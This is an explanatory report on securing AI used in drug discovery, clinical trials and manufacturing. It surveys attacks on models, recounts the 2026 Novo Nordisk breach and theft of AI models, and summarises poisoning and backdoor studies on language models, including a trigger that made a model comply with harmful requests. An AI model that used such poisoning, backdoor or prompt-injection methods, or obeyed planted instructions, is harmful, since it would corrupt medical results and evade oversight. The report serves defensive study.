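# Securing AI Models Used in Clinical Trials, Drug Manufacturing and Life Sciences Business Processes

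## How drug companies use AI and how such systems are attacked

Pharmaceutical companies and their contractors use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick drug targets, design molecules, match patients with clinical trials, score biopsies, monitor production lines and draft documents. Securing those systems is partly a matter of ordinary computer security, such as protecting accounts, networks and files. The rest is specific to machine learning, in which a model's behaviour is learned from data rather than written by programmers. Anyone who can alter the training data, or the data the model reads in use, may therefore be able to change its behaviour without changing any code.

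The *sponsor* of a clinical trial is the company or institution responsible for it. Many sponsors hire a firm called a *contract research organisation* (CRO) to run all or part of the trial. The hospitals and clinics that treat the participants are the trial's *sites*. The *endpoint* is the outcome measured to determine whether the treatment works.

### AI along the life of a medicine

This section follows a fictional new medicine from the laboratory to the pharmacy. The systems named are real, although in practice they are used for different diseases.

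The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine has one platform for finding drug targets, PandaOmics, and another for designing molecules, Chemistry42. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, applied both to idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a usually fatal scarring of the lungs. PandaOmics ranked genes using scientific papers, grant applications, trial records and molecular measurements of patients' tissue, and the gene for a protein named TNIK came first. Chemistry42 then generated candidate molecules from the protein's crystal structure and a specification of where a drug should bind. Chemists made and tested the most promising ones. The early compounds bound TNIK tightly, but they dissolved poorly and liver preparations broke them down quickly, so the team did another round of design. Getting from target to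 preclinical candidate took about 18 months.

The resulting drug, rentosertib, has gone further than most of its kind. According to the review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, patients on the highest dose in a 71-person phase 2a trial gained on average 98.4 mL of forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dosing in a phase 3 trial on 9 September. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, cautions that few AI drugs have reached trials at all and that their better record in phase 1 might not hold up later. For a thief, the months before publication are the attractive ones, because the ranked targets and the structures are still secret. Sabotage pays less at this stage, since a bad molecule has to survive the chemists' assays. (A good molecule that the model never proposes leaves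 no trace, though.)

The next step is to find patients for clinical trials. A team led by the US National Institutes of Health developed TrialGPT 2.0, a system built on a large language model, to help with this. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system takes information about the patient, a list of available trials, and a local policy on which kinds of trial to prefer. It returns a ranked list that gives each trial a score, a confidence estimate, reasons for and against, and a note of any missing information. Clinicians make the final decision. Between February and July 2026, a tumour board in Illinois (a panel of specialists who review cancer cases together) considered 27 cases for which clinicians and TrialGPT 2.0 had searched for trials in parallel. Of the board's final recommendations, 69% were trials that TrialGPT 2.0 had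 found and the routine search had missed.

That is a good result for patients, but it also shows how much the board depends on the system. The board can reject a bad suggestion, but it is far less likely to notice that someone has made the system leave out a suitable trial, because human searches tended to miss those trials anyway.

Suppose now the medicine treats metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Trials of such drugs can use liver biopsies for the endpoint, and AIM-NASH, a cloud-based tool, helps pathologists score them. It scores fat, ballooned cells, inflammation and scarring from a digital image of the biopsy slide. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA cleared 1st AI tool for liver disease trials*, pathologists review the entire slide and the tool's output before they accept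 or reject the scores. The sponsor, and eventually the regulator, relies on the accepted scores.

A committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted AIM-NASH for use in trials in March 2025. In December, it became the first AI drug development tool qualified by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025). Each decision applies only to a *context of use*, the specific role and scope of an AI model in answering a regulatory question. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* limits the tool to assisting a qualified liver pathologist with slides scanned on one model of scanner.

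Few published studies cover the use of language models while a trial is running. Of the 71 studies that Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) classified by trial stage in *Large Language Models Across the Clinical Trial Lifecycle*, 40.8% concerned analysis and 31.0% recruitment, but only 5.6% the conduct of the trial. Safety reporting nevertheless suits language models, because reports of harmful events come in as free text. A model can extract the drug, the reaction and the date and draft a summary, which a safety physician then checks. AstraZeneca and the software company Oracle formed an alliance in October 2026 to find trial patients with AI. They also hope to improve drug-safety monitoring, according to pharmaphorum's *AZ and Oracle team up on AI platform for clinical trials* (2026), but the alliance's first programme is about high blood pressure.

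In the factory, a model may use sensor readings or camera images to produce a warning, a prediction of quality or a new setting for the equipment. Operators act on the output, and the staff who decide whether to release a batch may do so too. In the office, an assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot reads a user's mail and files, and drafts replies, summaries and reports. Some assistants are now *agents*, software that prompts a model repeatedly and lets the model's output trigger actions such as opening a web page or running code. Almost anyone in the company may rely on an assistant's output, often without knowing which documents went into it.

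### What an attacker has to touch

The makers of AIM-NASH trained it on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, who had assessed over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials, according to Reuters' *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool* (2025). *Training* of this kind means showing a model examples with the right answers attached and adjusting its internal numbers step by step until its own answers are close to the right ones. The finished numbers are the *model weights*. Anyone who has them and the matching code can run the model. In *deployment*, the trained model scores slides that no one has labelled.

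The standard catalogue of attacks on such systems is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and current as of its March 2025 edition. It classifies each attack by the stage at which it happens, by what the attacker controls and knows, and by the property the attacker violates. Security specialists usually name three such properties: *confidentiality*, which fails when secrets leak; *integrity*, which fails when a system produces wrong results that suit the attacker; and *availability*, which fails when rightful users cannot rely on getting an answer in time. The NIST catalogue calls the first "privacy" and adds misuse, which means getting around a generative model's built-in restrictions. Misuse matters less to a drug company than the other three.

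| Attack | What the attacker must be able to touch | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Part of the training data, sometimes the labels | Integrity or availability |
| Backdoor | Training data, training code or weights, and later the input with the trigger | Mainly integrity |
| Model poisoning | The weights, or the updates that partners send in | Integrity or availability |
| Evasion | The input to a deployed model | Integrity |
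| Prompt injection | Text or images that a language model reads | Any of the three |
| Theft of model files | The computers that store them | Confidentiality |
| Model extraction | The ability to send queries and see answers | Confidentiality |
| Membership inference | Queries and answers, sometimes the weights | Confidentiality |
| Energy-latency attack | The ability to send queries that use up computing power | Availability |

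*Data poisoning* corrupts training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. An attacker with access to the training data can also plant a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Routine tests miss it because they lack the trigger. Attackers can also target the model's weights. In *federated learning*, several organisations train one model by sharing model updates while keeping their raw data private, and a dishonest partner can submit a poisoned update.

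Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world, and the confirmed cases they list are all outside medicine. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's filter, and someone fed doctored ransomware samples to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from data the public sent them. Poisoning a biopsy-scoring model with fixed weights is harder because the attacker must reach the data before training.

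An *evasion attack* needs no access to training. The attacker alters an input, often too slightly for a person to see, and the deployed model produces a wrong result. The nearest equivalent for language models is *prompt injection*, in which the attacker places instructions in the text or images a model reads so that it follows them instead of its task. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so they cannot reliably distinguish a sentence in a patient's file from an operator's command. The attack is called *indirect prompt injection* when the planted text is in a document that someone else asks the model to read. This is the main concern for a company that feeds outside documents to its models.

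In *model theft*, an intruder breaks in and copies the model's files, or a customer builds an imitation from the model's answers, which is called *model extraction*. The imitation can perform about as well on the task, but exact reconstruction from queries appears to be impossible. Besides using the model for free, an attacker who has the weights or a good imitation can test evasion attacks in private until one works.

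The last main class of attack concerns the training data. *Membership inference* means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in that data. The simplest method is to measure the model's error on the record. Training reduces a model's error on the examples it sees, so a record with unusually low error was probably among them. If a model was trained on data from a rare disease trial, knowing that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

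In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) object that the NIST scheme lists the same attack several times (model poisoning has three separate codes), and they propose eleven attacks sorted by technique. They also add attacks they find missing from the scheme, such as code injection, in which a model file carries ordinary malicious software. The complaint about overlap seems fair. A larger gap for a drug company is that NIST deliberately leaves conventional attacks on the platforms that run AI to conventional security guides, so its catalogue omits the plain theft of model files from a server, perhaps the most likely loss of all.

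Defences for AI models are weaker than those in cryptography, where mathematicians can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. No such proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in common use. Vassilev and colleagues describe most countermeasures as empirical, meaning that people adopt them because they seem to work, and say that new attack techniques could defeat them. They suggest that designers assume prompt injection will succeed whenever a model reads untrusted material, and limit what the model can do.

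### Who might attack, and what they can reach

The NIST catalogue ranks attackers by capability but does not identify them. Motive and access narrow down who they might be, though what follows is inferred rather than based on a count of incidents.

Extortion groups steal or lock files and demand payment. They don't need to understand machine learning, because a stolen password may open the server that holds a model's weights along with everything else. The attackers who broke into the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk in 2026 say they took AI models. Extortion groups can also delay a trial by locking the system that recruits its patients. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites industry estimates that each day of late enrolment costs a sponsor between $600,000 and $8 million in lost revenue. That range is too wide to be much use for budgeting, but even at the low end, a company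 might pay to get its recruitment system back.

Insiders such as data scientists, CRO employees and vendors' engineers may already have permission to edit training data, labels or code, which is all they need to poison a model. Researchers have also described backdoors that, at least in theory, no test could detect. If these prove practical, inspecting the finished model will not reveal them, and the company will have to rely on knowing who worked on it.

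Competitors are more likely to attack through legitimate access. A rival that subscribes to the same vendor's model, or takes part in the same federated project, can send many queries and study the answers. This is enough to attempt model extraction or membership inference, and it may look like normal use.

A state can carry out any of these attacks and can take its time. It can also attack further up the supply chain, for instance by publishing a doctored model for others to download, or by buying expired web domains from which a public dataset still draws its contents. Neither method is expensive, so other attackers can use them too.

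Trial sites and participants have the fewest technical means of all the attackers but the most direct access to a model's input. A site may earn money for each patient it enrols, and a participant may want the experimental drug or the payment. Neither has to break into a system, because the site writes the notes that a matching system reads and prepares the slides that a scoring tool analyses, while the participant supplies part of the medical history. They cannot reach the model's weights or training data, but evasion and prompt injection require neither.

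### Why medicines are a special case

Drug companies face most of the same attacks as banks and retailers. The first difference is that more organizations handle the data. In the alliance between AstraZeneca and Oracle, AstraZeneca supplies scientific and regulatory expertise, Oracle supplies the cloud, and M42, a health company in Abu Dhabi, works with them to find patients with uncontrolled blood pressure. A full trial adds sites, laboratories and usually a CRO. In Clinical Leader's *Understanding And Preserving Data Flow Integrity In AI-Assisted Clinical Trials*, Dawn Wydner, a consultant formerly at the FDA, describes how sites capture the data, sponsors' systems receive them, CROs review them, and someone transforms them for analysis. AI may be used at several of these steps. Wydner says a sponsor remains responsible for any work it delegates. The sponsor's *attack surface*, meaning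 all the points at which an attacker can put something into a system or take something out, therefore includes computers that it neither owns nor runs.

Traceability makes this harder. Sponsors have to keep records that let an inspector reconstruct, possibly years later, where a figure came from and who or what changed it. Wydner extends that requirement to every AI tool used along the way. Privacy, however, can be a reason to keep less data. TrialGPT 2.0's web interface keeps what users enter for no more than 24 hours, which limits what a thief could find there. But anyone asking a year later why a patient never heard about a certain trial would need records kept elsewhere.

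Drug companies are also slow to change their systems because they work under *GxP*, the family of good-practice rules for clinical (GCP), laboratory (GLP) and manufacturing (GMP) work on medicines. These rules require a company to validate a computer system, which means documenting that it does its intended job, and a significant change can mean testing it again. A frozen model can't learn bad behaviour from its users as Tay did, but a model with a known weakness may stay in use while the company completes the paperwork for its replacement. The surrounding equipment is also hard to change. A laboratory that replaces the scanner named in the EMA's opinion on AIM-NASH is no longer working under the conditions the agency reviewed.

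The most serious difference is the harm a small, unnoticed change can do. Staff notice a locked server within minutes, but a biopsy score that is one grade off looks like any other score. EMA allows AIM-NASH to be used to help decide who enters a trial and to help judge whether the drug worked, so one fault could distort both. Errors that affect treated and untreated patients alike tend to blur the difference between them, so a saboteur who wants a good drug to fail need not know who received it. Making a useless drug look effective is harder. In a blinded trial, where patients and doctors do not know who is getting the drug, the attacker would first have to find that out or find something in the images that reveals it.

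## The 2026 Novo Nordisk breach and the AI models the attackers say they took

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, has confirmed that intruders copied its data in 2026. An extortion group called FulcrumSec says the stolen data included more than thirty AI models and dozens of research datasets, but Novo Nordisk has not confirmed this. Nearly all public information about the models and how the intruders reached them therefore comes from FulcrumSec, which was trying to sell them.

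### The breach by date

FulcrumSec copies a victim's data and threatens to publish or sell it. It doesn't encrypt anything, so systems keep working and staff may not notice the theft. The group has claimed about 25 victims since September 2025, according to *The FulcrumSec playbook*, an analysis for the security company Sysdig (Morin, 2026).

FulcrumSec says it got in in March 2026 and stayed for about two and a half months, according to DataBreaches.net's *FulcrumSec Leaks Novo Nordisk Data After $25M Demand Goes Unpaid* (2026). Information Age reports the group's claim that Novo Nordisk's security team first detected part of the intrusion about two weeks after the group got into the company's accounts on GitHub, a service where programmers store code, and about three weeks after it got into the company's Microsoft Azure cloud. FulcrumSec told DataBreaches.net that its first GitHub credential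 worked for about a month. If both figures are right, that credential kept working for about two weeks after the company detected the intruders. Novo Nordisk has not published a date of detection.

FulcrumSec told Reuters that it first wrote to company executives around 1 June, and that the company's representatives replied on 3 June from a random e-mail address. The Straits Times' *Novo Nordisk hack claims $32m extortion attempt* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, gives the demand as 25 million US dollars (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). Novo Nordisk (2026) disclosed the breach on 11 June. The group says the company stopped negotiating that day and refused to pay. It also says the talks had lasted "several weeks", but its own dates span only about ten days.

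*FulcrumSec Targets Novo Nordisk, Leaks Clinical and Research Data* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the first files appeared on 15 June. By the next day, FulcrumSec had put 264 GB on its leak site. It released three AI models as samples but held back most of the AI material and said it was looking for private buyers.

FulcrumSec later published a second batch, "Stage 2", which it described as the machines and datasets behind Novo Nordisk's new products. Paubox, a healthcare e-mail company relaying a report by GovInfoSecurity, gives the size as about 1.05 terabytes. FulcrumSec claimed that Chinese buyers had shown considerable interest but that it preferred to give the data away. It had told Reuters in June that releasing data for free does more than a private sale to frighten the next victim into paying.

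### What the company confirms and what the attackers claim

Novo Nordisk has confirmed the following:

- Someone gained access to "a limited number of internal IT systems" and copied non-public data, including personal data.
- The personal data included coded records of participants in some clinical trials, with sex, year of birth, biomarkers, health data and habits such as smoking. In its notice to participants, Novo Nordisk said that the intruders did not get the information that links codes to names.
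- The intruders also copied contact details of health professionals. A letter from Novo Nordisk (2026) warned the people affected about targeted phishing and messages from impostors.
- The company took some systems offline for a time, while its core business kept running.

FulcrumSec claims a great deal more. The HIPAA Journal's *Hackers Claim Responsibility for Novo Nordisk Cyberattack* (2026), Information Age and The Straits Times report these items from its posts:

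- about 1.3 terabytes of data, copied over more than two months
- some 4,750 repositories of source code
- the structures of more than 41,000 proprietary compounds, material on five undisclosed drug programmes, and the manufacturing recipe for a major drug
- coded records of about 11,500 trial participants and more than 163,000 employee records
- data about software and machinery in the company's factories, which the group says it will not release
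- more than thirty trained AI models and over seventy datasets

The two lists overlap on the trial records but not on the models. DataBreaches.net reports that about 11,000 of the trial records came from SELECT, a trial of whether semaglutide (the active ingredient of Ozempic and Wegovy) prevents major cardiovascular events. It warns that anyone who later obtained the key, or matched the records with other datasets, might be able to identify the participants. "Non-public data" could include source code and model weights, but Novo Nordisk has not said whether it does.

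### The claimed route

FulcrumSec says it used each credential it found to reach systems that held more credentials. According to the group, the first were working credentials that developers had left in the JavaScript code of two publicly reachable websites. A website sends this code to every visitor's browser, where anyone can read it. Morin describes both as test or development sites that the company had probably forgotten.

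One of those credentials gave the intruders access to hundreds of private code repositories on GitHub, which they copied and searched for more secrets. They say they found access tokens, database credentials and passwords for service accounts, which programs use to log in to other programs. They used these to get into the company's Azure and Amazon cloud services. They also reached a vault of drug-discovery data, and they say they did this after the company knew about the breach.

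The last places FulcrumSec says it reached matter most for AI. They were Novo Nordisk's accounts at Hugging Face, which hosts public and private models and datasets, and Okta, which manages employees' log-ins to many other services. FulcrumSec also says the company noticed neither intrusion before the group contacted it.

Press accounts differ about the first step of the breach. SecurityWeek reports a GitHub access token, which DataBreaches.net quotes the group as saying it found in website JavaScript. The HIPAA Journal and Morin add a second credential, found on a second site, for an Azure container registry, which stores packaged software. CybelAngel's *What the Coverage Is Getting Wrong* agrees that there were two credentials but calls the second a token for Azure DevOps, a different Microsoft service for managing code. The registry version has slightly better support because the HIPAA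 Journal is summarising the leak site itself. All these versions rest on FulcrumSec's own account, so repetition by several outlets is not independent confirmation.

### The AI inventory

Reports differ slightly on how many models and datasets the attackers say they took. Information Age quotes the leak site as listing "33 trained models and 75 datasets" from Hugging Face. The HIPAA Journal reports over 30 models and 73 datasets, and Paubox reports 30 and 70 for the Stage 2 release. Paubox's figures look rounded, or FulcrumSec may have published slightly less than it listed. The difference between 73 and 75 datasets remains unexplained. The Hugging Face material makes up 1.06 of the claimed 1.3 terabytes, or about four-fifths, mostly because image collections and model files are large.

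The three sample models illustrate what the group says it has. One is a chemical language model, which learns from molecules written as strings of characters and can then propose or score new ones. Another is a general-purpose model of cell images. The third converts chemicals and peptides (short chains of amino acids, such as semaglutide) into numerical descriptions used for several prediction tasks, and Novo Nordisk apparently built it around its own internal data. The group says the Stage 2 release also contains about half a terabyte of cell-painting images. In cell painting, researchers stain the parts of a cell with different dyes and photograph it to see how a compound changes its appearance.

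A different inventory circulated the same week. It lists one 16.7 GB *checkpoint* (a saved copy of a model's weights), source code, and the records or settings of 113 training runs. *Novo Nordisk Clinical Trial Data Targeted in Data Attack* (Proffitt, 2026) attributes this theft to a second attacker, TheUSERS007, based on what that attacker told DataBreaches.net. Paganini, quoting the website Ransomnews, attributes it to FulcrumSec and adds that the model reportedly handles text, images and measurements of gene activity, and that the files included code for an internal tool named NovoPert.

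TheUSERS007 is the more likely source. DataBreaches.net was in direct contact with that attacker, and Apostol's *Hackers Claim 1TB Data Theft from Wegovy and Ozempic Maker Novo Nordisk* dates the first report of the claim to 16 June, a day before Paganini's article. FulcrumSec also describes a different kind of data, a collection from a hosting account, whereas the other inventory includes settings and access keys for a computing cluster, as if someone had copied the machine on which the model was trained. Fierce Pharma's *Novo security breach claimed by hacking groups seeking multi-million-dollar ransoms* reports that the two attackers took different data.

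The conflict is not fully resolved. Proffitt lists a 500 MB dataset where Paganini lists one of about 407 MB. Novo Nordisk had not acknowledged a second breach when pharmaphorum's *Hacking ring seeks to extort Novo Nordisk after cyberattack* appeared. TheUSERS007 claims to have broken in between 5 and 7 June and demanded 50 million dollars, which the company did not pay. FulcrumSec calls that attack separate from its own and, according to the HIPAA Journal, potentially genuine. TheUSERS007 also says it got in with "venomware", supposedly a self-learning AI engine for stealing intellectual property. That claim deserves more suspicion than the list of files because it also serves as advertising.

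FulcrumSec gave DataBreaches.net a list of more than 700,000 files and has published data that outsiders can examine. Thomas Willkan, who tracks the group at the security firm Lab-1, told Reuters that its claims are "usually quite legit", but Reuters could not immediately verify the data.

Novo Nordisk did have an enterprise account on Hugging Face. In a November 2025 copy of the account's public page, the company described the account as a proof of concept for sharing models, warned "Do not use for sensitive data," and said it was assessing how to use the platform for such data. It may have finished that assessment and moved valuable models there before March, or staff may have ignored the warning. The models on the account may also have been less sensitive than FulcrumSec claims.

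No public finding from September onwards appears to have settled the matter. In December, pharmaphorum's *Roche hit by cyberattack, with hackers seeking ransom* (2026) listed the Novo Nordisk breach among the year's attacks on drug companies but added nothing about the models. In the Roche attack, a group calling itself Inception claims to have about 169 GB of data on patients, employees, health professionals and partner organisations, and it threatened to publish on 4 December. pharmaphorum reports that Roche confirmed the attack, although the company statement it quotes refers only to "reports concerning a potential cybersecurity incident". The data reportedly taken includes no models or training data, and nothing else so far suggests that the attack affected AI, but Roche is still investigating.

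### What a thief gains from a model

To run a stolen model, a thief needs the matching code as well as the weights. That code is public for a standard design, but the thief has to steal it or work it out for an in-house one. With both, the thief has the owner's exact model rather than the imitation a rival could build from its outputs. The thief can also *fine-tune* the model, or continue training it on other data, which usually costs far less than training one from scratch.

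A thief who has only the weights must guess where the model is reliable. A model that predicts how tightly a molecule binds to a protein may do well on molecules like those in its training data and badly on others, yet assign equal confidence to both predictions. The training data would show which molecules were used. The training code would let the thief rebuild the model, correct it or extend it to new diseases, and the logs of past runs would show which settings had failed. Ransomnews, quoted by Paganini, says a competitor with the full set "inherits capability, not just records". The data are also useful without a model, because each cell image or laboratory measurement is the result of an experiment that the thief no longer has to run.

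FulcrumSec said that publishing the data was better than letting "some lab in Suzhou skip a decade of R&D", but as a seller it had reason to exaggerate what the data was worth. A discovery model shortens the list of molecules worth making, but a lab would still have to make them, test them in animals and run the trials, which are the slow parts. A drug company would also find it awkward to explain to regulators and patent lawyers where its candidates came from. The group admitted that it barely understood the models and would need to consult experts to learn what they were worth.

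### Copying, revoking and altering

Novo Nordisk could make a stolen password useless by changing it, but it has no similar way to disable a stolen model. The file runs on the thief's own computer, and each buyer can make more copies. Paying a ransom doesn't change this, because the company cannot check that the thief has deleted every copy. Encrypting the stored weights helps only if the thief gets the file without the key, and anyone who breaks into an account that can open the model may well get both.

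The owner can keep collecting data and training new models, which will make the stolen one outdated. Ransomnews argues that a checkpoint with its data and code "does not lose value when it leaks", which seems too strong. The model works as well as before, but the owner no longer has exclusive use of it, and neither does anyone who bought it privately before the group published it for free.

Copying files at least leaves the originals intact. Matt Kimpel, a security chief with no connection to Novo Nordisk, told Proffitt that secretly changing research data can do more harm than leaking it. The same is true of models. If an intruder with permission to write to the company's model store had replaced a model with a slightly worse version, chemists would have kept using it, made the molecules it ranked highly and blamed the poor results on the difficulty of the problem. If the intruder had altered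 trial records, the company could have drawn wrong conclusions about a drug's safety.

Neither FulcrumSec nor Novo Nordisk has suggested that anyone altered anything, and the AI that the group lists is for research, not for scoring a trial's endpoint. The attackers' silence is weak evidence that nothing was altered, because a saboteur, unlike an extortionist announcing a theft, has every reason to keep quiet. *Cryptographic hashes* would provide firmer evidence. These are short fingerprints that a program computes from a file and that change if even one character of the file changes. A company that recorded each model's hash when it approved the model can compute the hash again after a breach and check that it matches. The company has to keep the recorded hashes where the intruder could not reach them, since someone able to replace a model might also replace its hash. If the models came from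 a public hub, the company also has to ask whether they were sound when it downloaded them.

### Defences along the route

The attack, as FulcrumSec describes it, required no new technique, so ordinary security measures could have interrupted it at several points. The earliest is *secret scanning*, in which a program searches code for strings that look like credentials. CybelAngel points out that a scanner watching the company's repositories would have missed the first secrets, because they were exposed in the code that the websites sent to browsers. The scanner has to examine that code as well, and the company has to know which of its sites are public. CybelAngel sells a service that finds forgotten sites, but its argument is still sound. Scanning the private repositories would have helped with the next step, by letting the company find and remove the passwords that the intruders say they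 found there.

Scanners miss some leaked credentials, so it also matters how long a credential lasts and how much it gives access to. Morin recommends replacing long-lived tokens with *short-lived credentials* that give access to very little. A token that lasted an hour would almost certainly have expired before FulcrumSec read it, and a token for one repository would not have opened hundreds. Morin calls a 90-day expiry a dramatic improvement over a token that is years old, but FulcrumSec says its first token worked for only about a month, so a 90-day limit might have made no difference here.

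*Separate storage for weights* would have made it harder to get from code and cloud services to the models. The company would keep its valuable models in a store that no developer's token or service account can open, and require a second person to approve access. But the attackers also claim to have broken into Okta, a log-in service. If the store relies on the same log-in service as everything else, an intruder who controls that service may be able to approve the request too. At least one approval should therefore depend on something outside that service, such as a physical security key.

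*Export limits* cap how much data an account can download, so they apply to the final step, taking the data out. To slow the theft at its claimed pace, the cap would need to be below about 14 GB a day, which is 1.06 terabytes spread evenly over two and a half months. That daily volume may not look unusual in a company that trains models, and at that rate a single 16.7 GB checkpoint could be taken in little more than a day. Limits on volume therefore protect large image collections better than individual models. For the most valuable models, it would be safer to forbid downloads and let staff send questions to a copy on the company's own servers, so that only answers leave the store.

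*Download alerts* look for unusual behaviour by authorised accounts. According to Morin, FulcrumSec moves data out over weeks with legitimate transfer tools, so antivirus software has nothing to detect. An alert could still have fired when one token copied hundreds of repositories or an account began reading datasets it had never opened before. It might also have caught the Hugging Face downloads, but only if the security team was receiving that service's activity records. If FulcrumSec is right that nobody noticed it there or at Okta, the records from both services were either missing or unread.

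*Full credential rotation* after detection might have protected more than any of the other measures, because by FulcrumSec's account the company could have done it within weeks. The group says that Novo Nordisk cancelled the first GitHub token but left other credentials working, and that weeks later the intruders were still finding useful ones, which they used to open the drug-discovery vault, among other things. Besides cancelling the stolen token, a company has to replace every credential the token could have exposed, which in this case meant every password and key in hundreds of repositories. The work is slow and disruptive because any program that relies on an old password stops until someone gives it the new one. It goes much faster if the company already has a list of what each credential opens.

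## Poisoned training data and tampered downloaded models

An attacker may be able to corrupt a drug company's model without breaking into the company's accounts, which the intruders at Novo Nordisk had to do before they could copy anything. Drug companies train models on text, images and patient records that other people produced, and they often start from a model downloaded from a public site. If an attacker has already altered the data or the downloaded model, the company builds the damage into its own model. The evidence that this works comes from experiments and hypothetical scenarios rather than from incidents at drug companies.

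### False medical text in a public training set

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text that developers use to train language models. According to the technology news site TechSpot, the team chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which together appear in about 4.5% of The Pile's documents. They used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write convincing but false articles. In copies of The Pile, they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the three fields with this text, then trained language models on the copies. The resulting models made more errors on the targeted topics and produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the team had not targeted.

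The researchers altered only their own copies of the dataset. A real attacker would have to get false text into someone else's copy, and NYU Langone, the hospital system where the lead researchers work, explains how that might happen. Developers collect training text with programs that copy web pages, including parts of the code that visitors never see on screen. A false article hidden there could end up in a training set without anyone seeing it. One of the team's examples was an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

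The team then lowered the dose, using 2,000 articles with false claims about vaccines to replace one million of 100 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.001%. This led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. TechSpot instead reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at that dose, but that figure means little without the share for a clean model. On either figure, the poison makes the model somewhat more likely to write harmful things but does not come close to giving the attacker control of it.

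The poisoning is hard to notice because the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the team tried. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that early medical benchmarks such as MedQA consist of closed, examination-style questions, which mainly test recall. A model can pick the right option from a list and still write something false in a paragraph. A benchmark that covers all of medicine will also contain few questions about any one poisoned topic, so even a model that gets all of those wrong loses very little of its score.

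In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) measured the gap between what a model answers and what it does, using easily scored facts. They trained eight language models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and trained matching models on the true statements. In direct comparisons of the two capitals, the poisoned models preferred the false one 95.8% to 100% of the time. They then had each model answer a series of yes-or-no questions and used a fixed rule to turn the answers into a choice among eight cities. The poisoned models' answers led to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the truthful models' answers did.

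More worryingly, a model can also pass the direct test and still choose the false answer. In the smallest model, at half the dose, 63 choices changed from the true capital to the false one, and 26 of them involved facts that the model still got right on the direct test. One of the larger models scored only 0.31 percentage points below its truthful counterpart on MMLU, a general benchmark of about 14,000 questions, and a difference that small could be due to chance. Goh and colleagues recommend newer benchmarks that test clinical reasoning, arguing that corrupted logic is more likely to show up there. Tian and Rizoiu's results suggest also testing the model on the job it will do. For example, a company that wants a model to draft safety reports should give it safety reports with known contents and check the drafts.

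Alber and colleagues tried to repair their poisoned models with better prompts and further training on instructions, and neither worked. They had more success checking what the models wrote. Their program picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks them up in a *knowledge graph*, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. If the graph does not support the link that the answer makes, the program flags it. The screen caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines recall *R*, the share of harmful passages caught, with precision *P*, the share of flags that are correct:

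F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Precision is therefore about 80%. For every 1,000 harmful passages in a similar mix of text, the screen would catch 919, miss 81 and wrongly flag about 225 harmless ones. A safety physician could accept the screen as a second reader, though perhaps not as the only one. The bigger problem for a sponsor is that a knowledge graph contains established knowledge, and the effects of a drug in a trial are not yet established. If a model wrote that the experimental drug was safe to take with a common blood thinner, the graph might have no entry to check that claim against.

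### The 250-document experiment

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters (weights) trained on two trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. That is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much text, so the estimate assumes that an attacker has to control a fixed share of the data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that this assumption can be wrong.

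Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models normally get more text, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The team also varied the amount of clean text in some runs and ran each configuration three times, training 72 models in total.

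To test the backdoor, they measured *perplexity*, which is high when text is unpredictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly garbled output. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. It did not make the model state false medical facts, leak data or favour one drug over another, and gibberish is about the easiest failure for a user to spot. The researchers chose it because they could measure it during training. In a second test, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. In a third, the researchers poisoned the fine-tuning data so that a trigger made the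 model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In both of these additional tests, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. The largest model trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger models.

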